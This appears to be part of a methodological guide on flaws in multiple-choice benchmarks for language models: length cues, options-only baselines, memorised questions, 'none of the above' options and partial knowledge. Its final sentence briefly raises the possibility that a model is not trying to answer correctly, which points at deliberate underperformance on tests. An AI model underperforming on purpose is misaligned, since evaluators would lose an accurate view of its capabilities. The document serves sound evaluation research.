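Length is the easiest clue to manipulate. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write longer versions of the options in MMLU questions without adding hints. They then replaced either the correct option or one wrong option with its longer version and left the other three unchanged. In their example, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

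| Model | Original MMLU (%) | Change with a longer correct option (points) | Change with one longer wrong option (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | +28.7 | −24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7 | +16.4 | −18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | +8.7 | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | +20.1 | −11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | +14.8 | −8.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5 | +10.7 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | +4.5 | −1.9 |

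The smallest model's score ranged from 36% to 89% on the same questions. Its original score of 60.3% corresponds to a k of about 47%. The low of 36% is below that, so the longer wrong option attracted the model's guesses and also led it to miss answers it otherwise seemed to know. GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points.

The falls are stronger evidence than the rises, because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it rewrote the options and may have made that answer more convincing as well as longer. The researchers checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in only one, but they may have missed subtle differences in tone.

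The models seem to prefer an option that is either longer or shorter than the others, not simply a long one. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all three wrong options, which made the short correct one stand out, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.8%, almost the same as on the original test, and Llama 3.1 70B rose to 82.4%.

Newer work finds the same weakness in models that answer questions about images. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 64.9% of birds correctly when all the descriptions were equally long, and 93.4% when the correct one was longer. Telling the model to reject three options first lowered these figures to 52.8% and 81.8%, but the gap stayed at about 29 points.

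### Is it wrong to use the options?

Choosing among possible answers can be part of the skill a test measures. A doctor who rules out three of four diagnoses is using medical knowledge, and substituting each option into an equation is a valid way to solve it. For this reason, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that it is not always a flaw when a model answers correctly without seeing the question. They compare these answers to the informed guesses of students with partial knowledge.

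People usually read a test score as a prediction of how a model will do when someone simply asks it a question. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. A model that can recognise the right drug in a list may still fail to name it when a user asks without giving a list. The score then overstates what the user will get, even if the model inferred the answer cleverly from the options. Chandak and colleagues argue more formally that telling a correct answer from incorrect ones is a different task from producing it.

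Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on how the score will be used. If a model will sort messages into fixed categories, its accuracy with options is the right measure, and ruling out categories is a legitimate method. If the score is meant to measure what the model can recall or work out by itself, help from the options is measurement error, even when the model has to reason to use it. A preference for the longest option is a fault in both cases.

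### An options-only baseline

The precaution that takes the least work is to run the test again without the questions and report the result beside the main score. This takes one extra call per question, or four if the options are cyclically shifted to cancel label preference. The prompt should tell the model to choose by any means it can. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced such an instruction with the standard prompt from UK AISI's Inspect software, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's options-only accuracy on ARC fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. They attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer.

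*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) lists five simple rules that don't require a model: choosing the longest option, the shortest, the one least like the others, the one most like the others, or the one that shares the most words with the question. If the correct option is among those tied, the rule gets a fraction of a point, such as half a point for a two-way tie. A test-maker can run all five rules in seconds to find out which clues give away answers.

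A high options-only baseline is a reason to inspect the questions, but it should not be subtracted from the main score. If a model gets 80% with the questions and 45% with only the options, it may still know many of the answers it could have guessed, so clues may account for anywhere from 0 to 45 points of its score.

Options that contain such clues need careful rewriting. In one ARC item, the options for what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

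*MedQA-MM* (2026), a medical benchmark with images, uses GPT-5.4 to lengthen one or two wrong options when the correct one is the longest, with instructions to leave the item alone if an edit could change the medical meaning. Applying this repair to every question would create a new clue. If the correct option on a four-option test were never the longest, a model could discard the longest and guess among the other three, raising its success rate from 25% to 33%. The correct option should be the longest about a quarter of the time.

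### Reasoning before the options appear

The tester can also give the model the question alone, let it reason to an answer, and only then show the options and ask for a letter. The test can still be scored automatically, but it requires two calls to the model and questions that make sense without their options.

Some models also answer correctly in free text and then choose a wrong letter in the second step. Raman and colleagues found that the rate of this error ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. They therefore gave credit if either answer was right, which is possible only when a program can grade the free text.

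A more serious limit is that many reasoning models can't immediately answer with a letter. They start reasoning again when the options appear, so they can still use the clues. The method works best for models whose reasoning can be turned off, such as Qwen3.

### Free-text answers

Leaving out the options removes every clue in them but makes grading harder, because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model needs no subject knowledge because it only compares the response with the reference answer.

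They used Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, to measure how well different grading methods agreed with correct grades on free-text answers to mathematics problems. Answer matching by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. Multiple-choice results for the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because the model being tested chose correct options for problems it could not solve in free text. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 as a matcher, but only 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the better matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

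In Chandak and colleagues' comparison of 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write less when they have no options to consider, and this roughly offset the expense of matching. The larger drawback is that many questions have to be removed. Some depend on their options to show what kind of answer the test-maker wants, and others have several correct answers. Removing them cut the two benchmarks by more than half and shifted the mix towards science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could gain undeserved credit by giving vague answers or listing several.

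Skipping this selection exaggerates the effect of the options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2,576 medical questions with and without options. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the free-text answers with the answer key, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them.

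They read this as a sign that much of the multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options. But a model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses evenly among four options should score about 63%, so guessing explains roughly 12 of the 31 points. The other 19 points are what Raman and colleagues call E. Even 19 is probably too high, because Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all the questions, including some that nobody could answer without the options, such as one that asks only for "the true statement" about a particular tooth.

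The comparison is still useful for ranking. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, and the gap widened for all six developers. Removing lucky guesses alone would widen a gap of 10.1 points to about 13.5, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that small models exploit the options more. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found that scores on questions about the news dropped less for stronger models, from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 21 for GPT-4o mini. Guessing could also contribute to this difference, because weaker models have more questions left to guess.

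## What relabelling leaves in place: memorised questions and partial knowledge

Most multiple-choice tests are public, so a model's training data may include the questions and their answers. The model may have memorised the letter of a correct answer or its text, and remapping only addresses memorised letters. For example, a model that memorised only "A" for the Jovian question would be right in the original order and wrong in the three shifted versions, where A labels another option, whereas a model that memorised "hydrogen" would be right in all four.

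The table compares two models. Both know 40% of the answers, have memorised another 20% and guess evenly on the remaining 40%.

| Result | Remembers letters | Remembers texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 70% | 70% |
| Each shifted version | 50% | 70% |
| Average over the four shifts | 55% | 70% |
| k calculated from the average | 40% | 60% |

Averaging over the cyclic shifts removes remembered letters from k completely, but remembered texts still count as knowledge.

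### What a drop after shuffling shows

Testers often shuffle the options to look for memorised answers. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) describes the assumption behind this method, which is that a model should score much higher on a version of a test it has seen than on a similar version it hasn't. When the second version only reorders the options, this assumption holds only if what the model memorised depends on their order. A model whose score doesn't drop has probably not relied on memorised letters, but it could still have memorised the text of every answer.

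A drop in score after shuffling doesn't prove memorisation either, because a loss of numerical order among the options or a preference for certain labels can also cause one. The evidence for memorisation is stronger if the same shuffle lowers the model's score less on similar questions that it can't have seen.

Models have many chances to learn the text of benchmark questions and answers. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions, and most of the contaminated entries it found matched both the question and the correct answer exactly. Some came from online quizzes, and others from papers and blogs that quoted a question as an example.

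Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested how reordering affects models known to have seen the questions. They took ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, used three detection methods to check that the models had not already seen the benchmarks, and then trained them on the test questions. The table shows how often three passes through the questions changed a result from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

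| Benchmark | Results changed, original order (%) | Results changed, options reordered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| ARC | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.3 | 30.1 |

Most of the effect of the training remained after the reordering. Some of this may not be due to memory, since extra training can also change a model's answers in other ways, but the figures are strong evidence that shuffling does not fully correct for contamination.

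Reordering also changed the result on 18.6% of MMLU questions for the models that had never seen them. So if a model gets a single question right in the original order and wrong after a shuffle, that is very weak evidence that it memorised the question.

*DMind Benchmark* (2025), a test about blockchain services, reports an apparently contrary result. Three models trained on all its questions and answers improved by at most 0.91 points, which the study attributes partly to shuffling the options. But the training adjusted only a small add-on to each model and may not have taught them the answers, in which case the result doesn't show whether shuffling works against memorisation.

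### Looking for memorised questions directly

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) uses reordering to detect memorised questions. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to the text of a question with its four options in each of the 24 possible orders. If the published order is the most probable, the model may have seen the question. This can reveal a memorised question even when the model would answer correctly in every order. However, even a model that has never seen the question gives a higher probability to an order such as 0, 1, 2, 3 than to 2, 0, 3, 1.

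Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, tested how well such methods detect leaked questions. For each of four models, they chose 600 questions that the model had answered wrongly, trained it on 300 of them, and used each method to try to tell the two halves apart. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that had leaked with the share of leaked questions that were flagged. Flagging every question would have scored 67 out of 100.

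On MMLU, the method that compares the 24 orders of the options scored between 79 and 85. A method that asks the model to reproduce the options scored between 82 and 88, and it also works without token probabilities. A third method keeps only the last seven words of a question and checks whether the model still answers correctly. It scored between 51 and 69, mostly worse than flagging everything.

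None of these methods shows how much memorisation raised a score. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models had memorised test questions without using them to answer. It also cites evidence that reworded copies of a question in the training data can raise scores even when a search for exact matches misses them.

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) proposes detecting memorised answers by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the same benchmark, then shuffling the options. This should make the test easier for a model that understands the question, because an answer about medieval law is obviously wrong for a question about planets. If a model has only memorised which texts are correct answers, all four options now match, so its score may barely rise or may even fall. However, a model that has memorised the question together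 with its answer will still pass.

### Replacing the correct option with "none of the others"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) removed the remembered answer text by replacing the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They tested models on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams.

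On MMLU in English, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for OpenAI's o3-mini, from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 66% to 9%, far below chance, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on memorised answers. But the models also lost half their accuracy on the private questions, which they can't have memorised because those questions were never public. Memory of MMLU explains at most the difference of 7 percentage points between the two tests, which also differ in subject and difficulty. The comparison between languages doesn't support the conclusion either. On average, the losses were slightly larger in the translations, by 1.6 points on MMLU and 0.4 on the private test, although the abstract reports larger losses in each test's original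 language.

The design also doesn't fully prevent a model from answering from memory. A model that has memorised "hydrogen" as the answer can choose "none of the other answers" because hydrogen is missing from the options.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, used a milder version that replaces one option at random with "None of the above", so that "None of the above" is sometimes correct. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on average across 18 open models and several benchmarks. When they wrote out their reasoning, GPT-4o lost 3.9 points and GPT-4o mini lost 8.2 on a group of MMLU-based tests.

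The size of these losses depends on how often "none" is correct. About 20% of MMLU questions ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one, and Elhady and colleagues left those unchanged. "None" is correct for a quarter of the other 80%, or 20% of the whole test. A model that scored 80% on the original test and never chooses "none" would lose up to 16 points.

*WiCkeD* also puts the new option last every time, so a model's preference for or against the last label affects the result. Wording such as "none of the other answers" makes sense in any position, so a tester can rotate the new option like any other.

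### Whether a "none" option tests a different skill

To pick the correct option, a model only has to rate it above the others, but choosing "none" requires it to reject every other option outright. A model could have the knowledge a question requires and still fail to reject them all.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this objection. Tam, Wu and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions they judged suitable for a "None of the above" option. When that option replaced the correct one, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When it replaced a wrong one, scores stayed close to the original, so the phrase itself doesn't confuse the models.

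Training Llama 3 8B on questions with "none" options raised its accuracy where "none" was correct from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions stayed at about 63%. The model learned to use the option without learning noticeably more about the subjects. Some of the gain came from choosing "none" more often, since accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where "none" was offered but wrong. The average over questions where "none" was correct and those where it was wrong still rose by about 10 percentage points.

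People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. The models' scores fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, probably because a model can calculate the answer and check it against the options.

Newer models still have the problem. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same medical questions in several formats. The table shows accuracy in percent.

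| Task | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct option | 90.6 | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| Name the three wrong options | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Answer in free text | 85.8 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Choose "None of the provided options" when it is correct | 64.1 | 55.2 | 63.5 |

GPT-5 mini answered 85.8% of the questions correctly without seeing any options, so on at least 21.7% of them it could produce the right answer but did not choose "none" when that answer was missing. Its low score in the last row is therefore a poor measure of what it knows.

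Part of the reason seems to be that the models tend to avoid the phrase. When Cocchieri and colleagues showed them only the options, GPT-5 mini chose "none" 5.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.2% and gpt-oss-120b 16.0%, compared with the 25% expected from uniform guessing. Avoiding it would make sense on ordinary tests, where such options are seldom correct.

Models still choose wrong options when the instructions allow them to choose none. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option, told models that there might be no valid answer, and deducted a point for choosing an invalid one. Even on questions that the models had reliably solved before, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5 mini 12.8% and GPT-4.1 nano 45.5%. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), which also allowed models to choose nothing, eleven models wrongly chose an option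 on 12.0% to 97.5% of the questions with no valid answer.

How often models choose "none of the above" also depends on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that models chose it for 93 to 100% of lists of random wrong options, but for only 7 to 37% of lists based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

A "none" option is therefore a good test of whether a model can reject a list with no correct answer, which matters when real users give it such a list. But it doesn't measure memorisation well unless the tester makes the same change to comparable private questions and looks only at the difference between the two sets of results.

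### New wording and new questions

Rewording a question can weaken memories that reordering the options leaves intact. In *PertEval* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues changed questions from four MMLU subjects in several ways at once. They used a language model to reword each question sentence by sentence. They then reversed the options, replaced the labels A to D with other letters, put the options before the question, and asked the model being tested to judge each option separately.

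GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 81.3% on the original questions to 59.2% on the altered ones, and it answered only 55.5% correctly in both versions. Lucky guesses that failed the second time would explain about 5 points of the 26-point gap between 81.3% and 55.5%. Li, Hu and colleagues suggest that rote memory explains much of the fall, but the changes to the format probably had a large effect too. GPT-4 Turbo chose extra options in 21.7% of its answers, up from 12%, which is a natural risk when a model has to judge each option separately.

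Testing the changes one at a time supports this. Reversing the options lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 2.1 points, rewording the question by 6.6, and putting the options first by 11.2. The last change hides no remembered text, and it lowered the score by 5.7 points even on questions so easy that all the models had answered them correctly in the usual format.

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the questions as well. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from the web and used filters and language models to select 20,000. GPT-4o reworded these, and a program shuffled the options and, in about half the questions, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They published 10,000 questions and kept the other 10,000 private. If developers train on the public half, their models should start to do better on that half than on the private one.

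GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the private questions. The results for each step show that memorisation does not explain the whole 14.6-point gap. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Version | MMLU | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Reworded | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 85.0 | 77.9 |
| Reworded and shuffled, with some "none" options | 79.8 | 73.4 |

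GPT-4o scored 8.2 points lower on the new questions before any changes, and the selection deliberately favoured fairly difficult ones. The "none" options lowered its score by another 4.5 points. Rewording and shuffling together lowered it by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions. The difference of 1.1 points is the part that best fits memory of MMLU's wording and order, although it leaves out answers that GPT-4o remembers however the question is worded.

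Estimates of how much of MMLU a model has memorised vary widely with the method. Hidayat and colleagues flagged 35% of the questions as memorised by a DeepSeek model, but they counted a question even if the model reproduced only one of its options. Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for exact matches in a sample and found that nine out of ten models reproduced less than 1% of the options.

Writing new questions is the most reliable protection against memorised answers, but the new test may no longer measure the same thing. Sun and colleagues had a language model write new recall questions based on those in MMLU. Training on the original questions then changed only 3.5% of results on the new ones, down from 14.8%. But models that had seen neither set got a different result on 34.5% of the new questions than on the originals. A private set of questions from the same source and of the same difficulty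 as the public test allows a cleaner comparison.

### Partial knowledge

The know-or-guess model leaves out partial knowledge. Suppose a language model can always rule out two of the three wrong options, but can't decide between the remaining two and picks one at random. It scores 50% in every variant, and the formula for k gives (4 × 0.5 − 1)/3 = 33%, although it doesn't fully know the answer to any question.

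Now suppose the model always picks whichever of the two remaining options comes first. If the correct option is at A, the model is always right. If it is at B, the model is right two thirds of the time, because the other remaining option is equally likely to be at A, C or D. The model is right one third of the time when the correct option is at C, and never when it is at D. The average across the four positions is still 50%, but in Nvr-A, where the correct option is never at A, the model scores only (2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 33%.

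The table compares both cases with a model that really knows a third of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest.

| Result | Knows a third, guesses the rest | Rules out two, picks at random | Rules out two, takes the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| k calculated from the average | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nvr-A | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Nvr-B | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| Nvr-C | 50% | 50% | 56% |
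| Nvr-D | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Correct option always at D | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All correct, four shifts | 33.6% | 6.3% | 0% |

Partial knowledge breaks the assumption that a model without the answer guesses labels with fixed probabilities, whatever the options say. Here the chance of choosing A depends on whether the option at A is one of the two that the model can't rule out. In the last column, solving the accuracy formulas for the guessing probabilities gives p_D = −0.5, which is impossible. A tester who gets a negative probability, or a placement accuracy clearly below k as with Mistral, can't interpret k as the share of answers the model knows.

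Partial knowledge is sometimes harder to detect. The four variant scores in the middle column are identical to those of the model that knows a third of the answers. The all-correct score distinguishes the two cases, but run-to-run variation can lower that score too.

The saved answers allow a more specific check. Over four shifts, a model that has ruled out two options picks at most two different options, whereas a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest picks three or four different options on about 44% of the questions.

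k still has some meaning in these cases. It rises from 0% for a model that can't rule out anything to 11% for one that can rule out one wrong option, 33% for two and 100% for all three. It works as an overall index of how much the model knows about the options, but it doesn't predict how many questions the model could answer without them.

### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

If the key is wrong, it still marks the same wrong option after remapping, so a model that chooses the correct option gets no credit in any version. With 5% wrong keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95% on every version. Its k is lower, at 93.3%, because the formula treats the answers marked wrong as failed guesses and deducts for an expected number of lucky guesses.

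Ambiguous questions can make a capable model look inconsistent. If two options are equally defensible and the model picks whichever comes first, its answer changes as the options move. This raises the flip rate, and the model gets no credit for the question under all-correct scoring, even though the question is at fault. Hidayat and colleagues note that MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, addresses wrong answer keys, unclear wording and questions with several correct answers.

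Altering a test can add new errors of this kind. One MMLU question asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", and one of the wrong options is "an embryo". Tam and colleagues point out that if "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They used GPT-4o to help exclude such questions, but its judgements matched human ones on only 72.4% of a sample, so some probably remained. Sun and colleagues found a question about the voting age that had been reworded to specify the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

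A remapped test can help find faulty questions. If several strong models choose the same "wrong" option in every order, an expert should check the answer key, although the models may share a misconception. If they keep switching between the same two options, both may be defensible. The tester should correct or remove a faulty question in every version and for every model.

A low score also need not show ignorance if a model is not trying to answer correctly.
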